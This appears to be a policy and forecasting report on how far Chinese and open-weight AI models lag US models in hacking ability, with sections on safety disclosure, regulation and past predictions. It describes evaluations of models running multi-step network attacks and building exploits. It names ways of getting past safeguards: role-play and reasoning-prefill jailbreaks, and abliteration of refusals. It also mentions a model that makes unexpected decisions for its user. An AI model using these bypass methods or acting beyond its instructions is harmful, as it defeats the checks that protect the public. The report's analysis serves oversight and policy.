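The lag in months carries over much better from general ability to cyber ability. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar in general ability to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and similar in cyber ability to Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI, CAISI's British counterpart, also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 on its short hacking tasks. On the same tasks, AISI found V4 Pro similar to Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older, whereas CAISI put V4 Pro's general ability eight months behind. US models had improved so quickly at hacking that a lag of a few months produced a large difference in scores.

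In AISI's earlier internal tests, open-weight models from January to September 2025 were six to ten months behind the frontier in cyber capabilities. AISI estimated that GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro were four to seven months behind. It warned that this estimate did not predict whether later open-weight models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April 2026.

The lag looks shorter on developers' own benchmarks. In DeepSeek's results, V4 Pro matched models only two months older. CAISI estimated a lag of eight months, using benchmarks it had chosen before seeing any results, including some that DeepSeek could not have trained on. Zhipu placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. But on PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, well below even Opus 4.6 at 60%.

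### A 32-step attack on a simulated network

AISI's hardest published comparison uses "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The model starts with access to one part of the network and must complete a 32-step attack, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in April 2026, and GPT-5.5 was the second, as Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports.

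V4 Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best models at hacking even when it was new. GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or had trouble sustaining a long plan.

Kimi K3 then completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, in tests that AISI and CAISI ran together before Moonshot published the weights. It appears to be the first open-weight model to do so. On average it reached step 17, while the most cyber-capable US models reached step 28.5. The two most reliable US models completed it in six and seven of ten attempts.

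How far open-weight models lag depends on how the threshold is defined. If a model has to complete the attack at least once, the threshold was first crossed on 7 April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. An open-weight model crossed it 111 days later, on 27 July, when Moonshot published K3's weights. If a model has to succeed in more than half of its attempts, K3 did not cross the threshold.

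One success in ten attempts is also a weak basis for estimating reliability. It is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, using a 95% confidence interval. If the true rate is 10%, someone who can keep trying has a good chance of succeeding eventually:

chance of at least one success in ten attempts = 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

Repeated attempts need not cost much. AISI estimated that a full-length attempt cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, compared with about $85 for Opus 4.6. A failed attempt on a real network could alert the defenders, but AISI's simulation has no penalty for setting off alarms. The simulation also contains a route that its designers made sure would work. The joint evaluation concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it a way in.

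### Building working exploits

An exploit uses a software flaw to give an attacker abilities they shouldn't have, such as control of the machine. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, tests how well models build exploits for 41 flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, then builds the most powerful exploit it can. It earns partial credit for milestones toward the most serious outcome, running any code it chooses on the target.

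In July 2026, K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. All of K3's credit came from intermediate milestones, because it never managed to run its own code on any of the 41 tasks. The most cyber-capable US models did so on an average of 20 tasks. At that point, the best open-weight models could complete some of the steps in an exploit of this kind, but not all of them.

Zhipu released GLM-5.3 the following month. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model could build complete exploits on its own in Anthropic's tests. It succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). On 100 tasks from a private Anthropic test, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%, while K3 and DeepSeek's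 V4.1 Flash succeeded in none (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*). The differences between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview are small enough to be due to chance.

Anthropic's researchers also used GLM-5.3 to look for previously unknown flaws. In one session it found several in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an exploit that could read any file on a computer whose user visited a malicious web page. In another test, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash received public information about two known flaws, one of them in Chrome, and chained them into an exploit. This took the model eight hours, required 20 minutes of a person's attention and cost $20.40.

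The browser attack seems to fit the OpenAI description of High cyber capability that mentions remote zero-day exploits. It is better evidence that an open-weight model has reached High than GLM-5.2's scores on short tasks. If it counts, an open-weight model would have first reached High in August 2026, six months after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. But researchers took part in the session, so the attack does not show what GLM-5.3 could have done alone. The attack is also well short of the Critical threshold.

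GLM-5.3 had caught up with Mythos Preview on these tests, but the best US models had improved by then. It succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts (12%), while the best US models in the July evaluation had succeeded on about half of the tasks. The two sets of tests may have used different settings, but a difference this large probably reflects a real gap.

The interval between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 gave defenders some of the preparation time that AISI describes. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations, which used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Finding a flaw protects users only once the software's owner fixes it and they install the fix, so this count only partly measures how well defenders used the time.

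### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

When Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it said it had deliberately made the model worse at hacking by removing cyber-related data from its training text and reinforcement learning tasks, while keeping general programming. The company said it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to the Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The filtered model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the filtering.

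The fall from 90.5% to 81.0% may be a difference of only two problems, because those scores match 19 and 17 correct answers out of 21. The other scores reported with them also fit a 21-problem test: 85.7% for an October version of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash (18 problems), 57.1% for GLM-5.3 (12) and 33% for K3 (7). If the test did have 21 problems, a difference of two could easily be due to chance, and the filtering may have had very little effect.

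K3.1 Pro's improvement over K3 is much larger than the effect of the filtering. *Closing in on Mythos 5*, by Colville, an analyst at the Australian think tank ASPI, describes the jump from 33% to 81% and concludes that filtering slows the growth of cyber ability but does not stop it as long as general coding ability keeps improving. Moonshot attributed the gain to better general coding data. This is some of the best evidence that general progress carries over to hacking. But Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on K3, which may already have learned from cyber data, so the result does not show that a model could acquire these skills from ordinary programming alone.

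The benchmark table in IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* also gives results on two public cyber tests. The second, ExploitGym, seems much harder than the first.

| Model | Weights | ExploitBench | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | open | 54.4 | 15.0 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | open | 74.7 | 20.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | private | 83.0 | 30.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | private | 91.0 | 34.5 |
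| GPT-6 Astra | private | 100 | 42.4 |

Even after filtering, K3.1 Pro was well ahead of GLM-5.3 but clearly behind the best US models. According to Colville, Artificial Analysis ranked K3.1 Pro the most cyber-capable open-weight model on its own tests and noted that the model refused no questions on safety grounds.

In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) thought it unusual for a company to describe such measures so frankly at a launch, but noted that nobody outside the company could check the numbers until the weights were released. Since November, others have been able to test the filtered model, but not the version that scored 90.5%. People who download the weights could also try to train the missing skills back in, though they would have little to recover if Moonshot's scores are right.

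### How far to trust the results

Testers can miss a model's abilities if their elicitation is poor, for example if they don't give it the instructions, tools or number of attempts it needs to perform at its best. AISI did not tailor its setup to the open-weight models and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly. In CAISI's mathematics tests, GLM-5.2 scored 5% to 10% lower without a prompt that Zhipu had supplied. A criminal group with months to spend on one model might get more out of it than a government tester working to a deadline, so this source of error is more likely to make the measured cyber lag too long than too short.

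The tests of K3 were especially limited. The evaluators could run only some of their cyber tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they had to estimate its overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone. They called the results preliminary.

Some testers have an interest in the outcome. CAISI belongs to the US Department of Commerce, and it presented its first DeepSeek evaluation as finding "shortcomings and risks". But it also found that V4 Pro was cheaper than the most comparable US model on five of seven benchmarks, and it reproduced DeepSeek's and Zhipu's own scores on some public tests to check that it was running their models properly. AISI, which belongs to a different government, rated GLM-5.2 similarly. This gives CAISI's findings some further support, though the two bodies work together.

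Anthropic competes with Zhipu and may gain if people see GLM-5.3 as dangerous. CAISI published its own assessment of the model twelve days before Anthropic did, and Fasano and colleagues quote CAISI as calling GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. That supports Anthropic's ranking of GLM-5.3 above other open-weight models more directly than it supports the near-tie with Mythos Preview.

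Refusal rates are a poor guide to what people could do with an open-weight model. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious cyber requests, but it refused none of the ten exploit-building tasks that CAISI gave it without stating a malicious purpose. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Asking it to play an attacking program worked 64% of the time, and writing the start of its reasoning for it worked 92%.

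Anyone with a model's weights can also use a technique called abliteration, which involves finding the pattern of internal activity that goes with refusing and editing the weights to suppress it. Anthropic's abliterated version of GLM-5.3 refused only 6% of harmful requests and could still do most ordinary tasks. CAISI did not test any modified models, and it describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2.

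CAISI and AISI turned off the external safeguards on US models to measure their full ability, but the public gets those models with the safeguards on. A Chinese model several months behind in ability could therefore be more useful to a criminal than a stronger US model that blocks the request.

### Biology and other dangers

When CAISI asked sensitive biology questions, GLM-5.2 answered more often and in more detail than the US models, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI measured whether the model answered and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answers were right. The test is therefore evidence about Zhipu's safeguards and not about whether GLM-5.2 could help someone make a biological weapon.

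General science tests show a small gap between Chinese and US models. On FrontierScience, which includes olympiad problems in physics, chemistry and biology, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5% and Mythos Preview scored 83.0%. On BioMysteryBench, a biology benchmark, six recent Chinese and US models scored between 78.9% and 81.9%, according to the table published with K3.1 Pro. K3.1 Pro scored 80.6%, ahead of Astra.

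Such scores are probably a better guide to dangerous knowledge of biology than to hacking ability, because answering hard questions resembles an exam more than carrying out a 32-step attack does. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that leading models first matched experts on its open-ended chemistry and biology questions in 2024 and now exceed that standard by up to 60%. If Chinese models trail by less than a year in this field too, the best of them should have passed the expert standard by now. But this is an inference from their general ability, and AISI warned against using its cyber results to judge other abilities. Building a weapon also takes laboratory skill, which written questions do not test.

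A forecast for a biological threshold needs a direct measure of how much a particular open-weight model helps people do dangerous work. CAISI's published evaluations of K2 Thinking, V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and K3 do not include one. They also contain no tests of chemical weapons, persuasion or a model's ability to evade human control.

The evidence on AI research, another capability that several safety frameworks track, is indirect. GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro scored slightly more than half as much as GPT-5.5 on PortBench, which tests long programming tasks. On PostTrain Bench, which tests how well a model can train another model, K3.1 Pro scored 36.5% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 44.6%, according to the table released with K3.1 Pro. Mozilla estimates that open models are 4.4 months behind, based on METR's time horizons, which measure the related ability to complete long tasks without help. None of these measures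 corresponds to a particular danger threshold, so forecasters who use them should allow a wider range of lags than for cyberattack.

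## What Chinese developers disclose about safety

Most of the evidence on dangerous capabilities in Chinese models came from government testers and Anthropic, a competitor, and the developers have published much less. OpenAI told the public when it concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level in cyber. No Chinese developer has made a comparable announcement, so forecasters have to infer from other evidence when a Chinese model crosses a threshold.

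### A US system card and the Chinese reports

OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) is a fair standard for comparison because it came out six weeks before R1 and describes the model that R1 nearly matched. OpenAI rated o1 under the first version of its Preparedness Framework, which had four levels of risk in each of four fields. It rated o1 medium for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and low for cyberattack and autonomous action, and it described the tests behind each rating. OpenAI had promised not to release a model rated above medium.

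| Publication | Thresholds named | Dangerous-capability tests | Outside testers | Safety results by release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *o1 System Card* | four levels in four fields | yes, in all four | Apollo Research (deception), METR (autonomy) | yes |
| R1 paper, January 2025 | none | none | none | no |
| R1 paper, September 2025 | none | none, but tests of harmful answers | some scores from Stanford's HELM | no, eight months later |
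| DeepSeek V4 report | no safety section | no safety section | no safety section | no safety section |
| Kimi K3 launch post and model card | none | none | none | no |

The longer version of *DeepSeek-R1* contains more safety material than any other Chinese publication in the table. DeepSeek wrote 1,120 test questions in Chinese and English about discrimination, crime, harm to people and ethics. It then combined such questions with 2,232 jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse. DeepSeek used an OpenAI model to judge whether each answer was unsafe.

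| Model | Unsafe answers to plain questions | Unsafe answers with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| R1 with DeepSeek's filter | 8.5% | 4.3% |
| R1 without the filter | 25.2% | 85.9% |

DeepSeek's filter checks users' requests for risky keywords, and V3 then reviews the flagged conversations. People who download R1 don't get this protection unless they build something similar, as DeepSeek recommends, so the bottom row is the relevant one for open weights. DeepSeek calls R1's own safety "moderate" and comparable to GPT-4o's, but that is true only of plain questions. The comparison is somewhat unfair to R1, because the US models' scores include the effects of any filters their developers run.

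These tests measure whether R1 will answer a dangerous question, but not whether the answer would work. DeepSeek acknowledges that better reasoning can make a harmful plan more practical, but it did not measure how much R1 would help someone carry out an attack.

DeepSeek published even less about safety with V4. The table of contents of *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) lists sections on Chinese writing and office work but none on safety. The company estimated that V4 Pro's reasoning was about three to six months behind the best models. That estimate helps forecast general ability but is of little use for predicting ability in cyberattacks or biology.

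Moonshot AI's launch post for K3 lists "excessive proactiveness" as a limitation. The company says K3 may make unexpected decisions for the user when instructions are unclear, and advises developers who need firm limits to write them into the model's instructions. This behavior is relevant to the risk of losing control of AI systems, but Moonshot treats it as a practical inconvenience.

In the K3 model card, Moonshot AI also reports how often safeguards interfered with competitors' models on one of its own programming benchmarks, which includes cybersecurity tasks. Claude Fable 5 refused or handed over 14 of the 80 tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards stopped 10. Moonshot gives no count for K3. CAISI reported that in the joint British and US tests, K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to build exploits or attack a network.

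A company that publishes no test results may still have run tests. The South China Morning Post reported in 2025, citing an unnamed source, that DeepSeek had privately tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack. But forecasters can't use unpublished results or check whether the tests were any good.

Moonshot was more open about removing cyber data from K3.1 Pro's training, but it did not say what score would have led it to keep the weights private.

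Open-weight developers in other countries also commonly say nothing about safety. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) surveyed the technical reports and model cards of popular open-weight models for mentions of certain safeguards. It found none in the documents for Zhipu's GLM-4.5, a language model from the South Korean company LG, or two image and video models from Britain's Stability AI.

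### Chinese rules and promises

China regulates generative AI mainly as a service that produces content. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. The rules forbid, among other things, content that undermines state power or national unity. They do not cover companies that develop a model without offering it to the Chinese public, so it is unclear whether publishing weights alone triggers them.

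A technical standard from 2024 sets out how providers should prepare for the assessment. It lists 31 risks, mostly about forbidden content, discrimination, commercial misconduct and people's rights. Under the standard, a model should refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it is supposed to refuse. According to the introduction, providers should also watch for models that can deceive people or copy themselves, and for the use of AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons, but the standard sets no test for any of these abilities.

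These rules may explain why DeepSeek's safety report concentrates on harmful answers. The instructions for DeepSeek's filter require answers to comply with local policies and avoid causing "extreme social division". They also forbid advice on hacking and controlled biochemicals. A company that prepares for this kind of assessment will learn a lot about what its model will say, but not necessarily how well the model can attack a network.

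The other arrangements deal more directly with dangerous capabilities, but they are voluntary.

| Arrangement | Binding? | Cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks |
|---|---|---|
| *Interim Measures* (2023) | yes, for public services in China | no capability tests |
| Technical standard (2024) | formally a recommendation, but used in registration | names all three, sets no tests |
| Seoul commitments (2024), signed by Zhipu | no | companies must set their own thresholds for severe risks |
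| Chinese industry commitments (December 2024) | no | safety testing in general, no thresholds |
| *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (July 2025) | no | proposes thresholds for all three |
| *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (September 2025) | no | names all three, sets no thresholds |

Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the first 16 to sign the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, defining the levels of severe risk it would not accept. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below those levels. Zhipu missed the deadline. A forecaster can't tell which models Zhipu would consider unacceptable, which is especially unfortunate given GLM-5.3's hacking ability.

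In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed a separate set of commitments organised by a Chinese industry alliance. They agreed to maintain safety teams, test their models by attacking them, protect data and be open about what their models can do. DeepSeek released R1 less than a month later without publishing results from any such tests. The commitments set no deadline for publishing results, so it is hard to say that DeepSeek broke them.

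The *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* is closer to government policy, because Chinese cybersecurity bodies wrote it under the direction of the country's internet regulator. It covers the risks that AI will make cyberattacks easier, that it will spread knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, that people will lose control of it, and that open-source models will be misused. Chinese officials take these dangers seriously, but the framework does not require companies to test for them before publishing weights.

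The Chinese document most like OpenAI's is the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, written by Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. It uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for risks that no developer should accept. A companion report applied these lines to recent models, including Chinese ones. It found that no model had crossed a red line and none had reached the yellow line for cyberattack, but it could not rule out that most had reached the yellow line for biological and chemical risks.

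That report shows that Chinese researchers can test Chinese models against published thresholds. But the cyber finding dates from July 2025, long before K3 or GLM-5.3. DeepSeek and Moonshot can also ignore the framework, because neither wrote it and no law requires them to follow it.

China's amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for stronger monitoring and assessment of AI risks, but it does not define a dangerous level of ability or require developers to publish test results.

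### How far foreign rules reach

The EU's AI Act applies to foreign developers who make a general-purpose model available in the EU, including by offering its weights for download. Their duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. DeepSeek has until August 2027 to bring R1 into compliance, because the model was already on the market when the duties began.

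For most models, developers must document the model, help companies that build on it, respect copyright and summarise the training data. A developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the first two duties. This exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, whose developers must also test the model, assess and reduce severe risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice lists biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack and loss of control among the risks to assess.

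DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro almost exactly at the EU's line for systemic risk, 10²⁵ FLOP. V4 Pro uses 49 billion parameters per token and trained on 33 trillion tokens, so its main training took roughly

6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This estimate is 3% below the EU threshold, but the EU also counts compute from later stages of training. If those stages added 5%, about what R1's training added to V3's, V4 Pro would be just above the threshold. The formula is too rough to determine which side V4 Pro is on.

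The lack of disclosure makes it even harder to tell whether K3 crossed the EU line for training compute. K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token, so it crossed the line if Moonshot trained it on more than about 16 trillion tokens. Nvidia, which also offers the model, lists the amount of training text as undisclosed. If Moonshot used as much text as DeepSeek used for V4 Pro, K3's training compute would be twice the line.

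Moonshot may have further duties because of K3's licence. Under the Commission's guidelines, a licence does not count as free and open-source if some users need a separate commercial agreement, and Moonshot requires one from large companies that sell access to K3. DeepSeek released V4 under the MIT licence, which has no such requirement.

Chinese developers that fully complied with the EU's rules would assess dangerous capabilities before releasing a model, but they would send most of the results to the European Commission, so forecasters might see only a summary. No Chinese company was among the first signatories of the EU's code of practice in August 2025. The Commission can fine a developer or order it to withdraw a model from the EU market, but it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

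US state laws are less likely to apply to these companies. California's SB 53 requires developers of the largest models to publish information about each new model, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar requirements. Neither law exempts foreign developers, but both cover only models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, about ten times the compute used in V4 Pro's main training.

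Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported that the White House told US companies on 4 August 2026 that it would not test Chinese open-weight models under its new AI safety framework. The Straits Times carried the report as *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House does not plan to publish the framework, so readers cannot check Bloomberg's account against the text.

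According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, so it exempts US open-weight models as well as Chinese ones. Companies can choose to submit a closed model for a government review of up to 30 days before release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) points out that such a system depends on companies wanting the US government's goodwill, which gives Chinese developers little reason to take part. Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reports that officials were considering extending the framework to open-weight models.

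The government has continued to test Chinese models in other ways despite the White House position, since it doesn't need a developer's permission once the weights are public. CAISI had already published its joint assessment of K3 in July and has since assessed GLM-5.3. Under the exemption, the government loses a chance to see test results well before release, but a voluntary framework was unlikely to provide that for Chinese models anyway.

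### Before and after release

Silence from a Chinese developer is weak evidence that its model is safe. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that a new model has reached a threshold. If its developer would announce a crossing 90% of the time, hearing nothing lowers the chance to

0.5 × 0.1 / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 9%

If a developer would never announce a crossing, the chance that its model has crossed stays at 50% when it announces nothing. DeepSeek and Moonshot are closer to this case, while OpenAI is closer to a developer that would announce a crossing. A list of announced crossings will therefore make Chinese models look safer than they are.

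After release, an open-weight model is in some ways easier for outsiders to test than a private US model. To test a private model's full capabilities, they need the company to switch off its safeguards. With open weights, they can remove the refusals themselves, train the model further and repeat the tests on the same model years later. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that people often defend open release because it lets more researchers audit a model and look for weaknesses.

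In August 2026, two weeks after K3's weights came out, Agarwal's *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (2026) tested the model for honesty, persuasion, resistance to jailbreaks and dangerous knowledge. The audit compared K3 on a Moonshot-hosted service with a copy of the weights on another company's servers. Moonshot's version had reasoning and a filter switched on, while the copy had neither, so the comparison can't show which change caused any difference in results.

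Competing developers also test each other's models. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on a model family unrelated to Moonshot's K2, gives results for K3 and DeepSeek's V4-Flash on 88 safety tasks, with more than 16,000 answers per model. It also covers tests of both models and GLM-5.2 in simulated browsers and file systems, where some tasks included malicious instructions. Like DeepSeek's own tests, these mostly measure how a model responds to harmful requests rather than how capable it is.

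Government testers have become much faster. CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models eight months after R1's release, and its scores for Kimi K2 Thinking about a month after that model's release. The joint results for K3 appeared four days before its weights, which was possible only because Moonshot did not publish the weights at launch.

Forecasters can often learn soon after release whether an open-weight model has crossed a cyber threshold, but defenders need to know sooner. Even with the early results for K3, defenders had only four days. For biological weapons, the delay could be much longer, because the published government evaluations include no comparable test.

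Chinese models whose weights are private, such as Alibaba's largest recent ones, are the hardest to assess. China does not require Alibaba to publish dangerous-capability tests, so one of its models could reach a capability threshold before any other model does, without anyone outside the company knowing.

US disclosure has gaps too. The US and British AI safety institutes tested o1 before its release, but OpenAI left their results out of its system card. In 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, arguing that it was not a frontier model, and Google published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after the model became available. Until SB 53 took effect in January 2026, publishing such documents was mostly voluntary for US companies. OpenAI sets its own thresholds and judges whether its models have met them, so forecasters who rely on its announcements are trusting the company's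 judgement.

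## Predictions made since R1

R1 gave forecasters a reason to include Chinese developers in their forecasts, and some soon did. Others kept asking only about US companies. By July 2026, a few commentators were declaring that China had caught up. Forecasts that mention Chinese or open-weight models are still rare, and most of them have not reached their resolution dates.

### A survey that closed as R1 came out

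The AI Digest survey described earlier closed on the day of R1's release, so its 421 respondents could hardly have taken R1 into account. Their answers show how accurately informed people could forecast a year of AI progress. Epoch AI compared the median answers with the results at the end of 2025. RE-Bench, in the first row, is a set of machine-learning research tasks on which a score of 1 matches human experts.

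| Question for the end of 2025 | Value given to respondents | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

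A model from any country could have settled the benchmark questions. The median forecast was close on most of them, with its largest error on hacking. Epoch AI's analysis suggests that some respondents did not extend the existing trend, while others expected companies to avoid reporting high scores on a cybersecurity test.

Leaving out Chinese models would not have changed the Cybench result, since CAISI found them far behind. Counting only open-weight models would have changed it a lot, since OpenAI's gpt-oss scored 49.5% in CAISI's tests. The median forecast of 62% was 20 points too low for the best model overall, but probably too high for the best open-weight model.

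Epoch AI counts all the questions about OpenAI's risk ratings as resolved except the one on persuasion. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for cyberattack from low to medium, and a 65% chance of the same change for autonomy, and both happened. The median respondent gave a 30% chance of a rise from medium to high for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Epoch AI counts that rise as having happened, but the survey's organisers left the question unsettled.

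That disagreement decides whether the forecasts look good. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so lower is better, and answering 50% every time earns 0.25. The median forecasts score

with the weapons question: (0.40² + 0.35² + 0.70²) / 3 ≈ 0.26
without it: (0.40² + 0.35²) / 2 ≈ 0.14

The respondents did slightly worse than guessing on the first count and much better on the second.

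### The Chinese company in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a detailed fictional account of the coming years. In it, the leading US company, OpenBrain, races against US competitors and a Chinese company called DeepCent. According to a footnote, DeepCent stands in for DeepSeek, Tencent, Alibaba and others with strong AGI projects.

In the scenario, OpenBrain's competitors are 3 to 9 months behind it. By mid-2026, DeepCent and similar Chinese companies are about six months behind OpenBrain's best models. The scenario gives no probability for either figure, but the six-month estimate has held up well. The main Chinese advances from R1 to Kimi K3 were between two and seven months behind Epoch AI's US trend line, and K3, in July 2026, was about five months behind.

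The list of companies has proved less accurate. Moonshot AI and Zhipu, which made several of the strongest Chinese models of 2026, were among the unnamed "others", and none of those main advances came from Tencent. The scenario used a single invented company, so it did not depend on guessing which real one would lead.

In early 2026 they checked their forecasts for 2025. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on quantitative measures had run at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. This says nothing about which country was ahead, but it matters for the open-weight crossing date. Suppose a forecaster expected a US model to reach some threshold two years after April 2025, and a downloadable model to reach it six months later. At 65% of the expected pace, the first crossing would take

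24 months / 0.65 ≈ 37 months

so both dates would slip by 13 months. The forecaster could be exactly right about the six-month lag and still be wrong by more than a year about when people could download the model.

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, another scenario from the AI Futures Project, returns to DeepCent, which is more than six months behind until the Chinese government steals the weights of OpenBrain's new model. The lag is again realistic. The theft is in line with Aschenbrenner's earlier expectation that China would advance through espionage. The scenario leaves open whether anyone else could ever download the stolen model.

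### Did a Chinese lab take the lead?

The State of AI Report makes about ten predictions each autumn, without probabilities, and grades them a year later. In 2025 it predicted that a Chinese lab would overtake US labs "on a major leaderboard", with LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) and Artificial Analysis as examples.

State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) counts this prediction as correct because Kimi K3 ranked first on LMArena's WebDev (web development) leaderboard in July 2026. It adds that K3 led on one major task but not overall.

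That grade is generous by the standard State of AI Report had set earlier, on a page it last updated before K3's success. The page required a lead on a leaderboard of broad ability that would survive routine updates, and stated that "a narrow subtask win does not clear the bar". K3 came third on Artificial Analysis's general index, so the prediction failed by this standard. But the prediction's original wording was looser, and K3 clearly met the even looser summary in Air Street Press' *The State of AI 2025* (2025), "A Chinese lab tops a global leaderboard."

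Another 2025 prediction was that a major lab would return to publishing frontier models to please the US administration. This matters because a US developer could also set the open-weight crossing date. State of AI Report's *Open Models Are Now Geopolitics* required a major lab to release or promise a model at or near the frontier, and to justify doing so by citing US competitiveness or policy. It did not count gpt-oss, which it judged a tier too weak.

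The prediction was also scored as a hit, based on open-weight releases from the US companies Poolside and Nvidia, a commitment from Reflection AI, and support from major labs for US open weights in general. The entry does not show that any of the new models came near the frontier. On the Artificial Analysis index, the best open-weight models of February, April, August and October 2026 were all Chinese.

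These were the only two of that year's ten predictions that came true. Five others were partly right and three were wrong. The 2024 edition had also correctly predicted that an open alternative to o1 would beat it on several reasoning benchmarks.

None of the nine predictions in the 2026 edition is about when a Chinese or open-weight model will reach a given ability, and one about cyberdefence products is limited to "US AI labs". Another is about whether an AI-led attack will steal the complete weights of a leading lab's private model. If the thieves then published the weights, the lag for that model's abilities could shrink to almost nothing.

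### When will an open model match Mythos?

Sentinel, a group of forecasters who watch for global catastrophes, considered a question much closer to the open-weight crossing date. On 13 April 2026, six days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Sempere (2026), in *Sentinel Global Risks Watch*, published their forecast of when there would be an open-source AI with "Mythos-level capabilities". Their average estimate was 15 December 2026, with a 90% range from 17 May 2026 to 29 May 2028.

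The question covers developers in any country but does not define "Mythos-level". The tests described earlier therefore give different answers.

| Possible meaning of "Mythos-level" | First open-weight model known to qualify | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Completes AISI's 32-step network attack at least once | Kimi K3 | 27 July 2026 |
| Builds working exploits about as often in Anthropic's tests | GLM-5.3 | August 2026 |
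| Scores about 161 on the ECI, as scaling01 estimated for Mythos Preview | none in the September edition (Kimi K3 scored 157.3) | open |

The model arguably arrived four months before Sentinel's average date if judged by its ability to carry out cyberattacks, but by the standard of general ability it had still not arrived in September.

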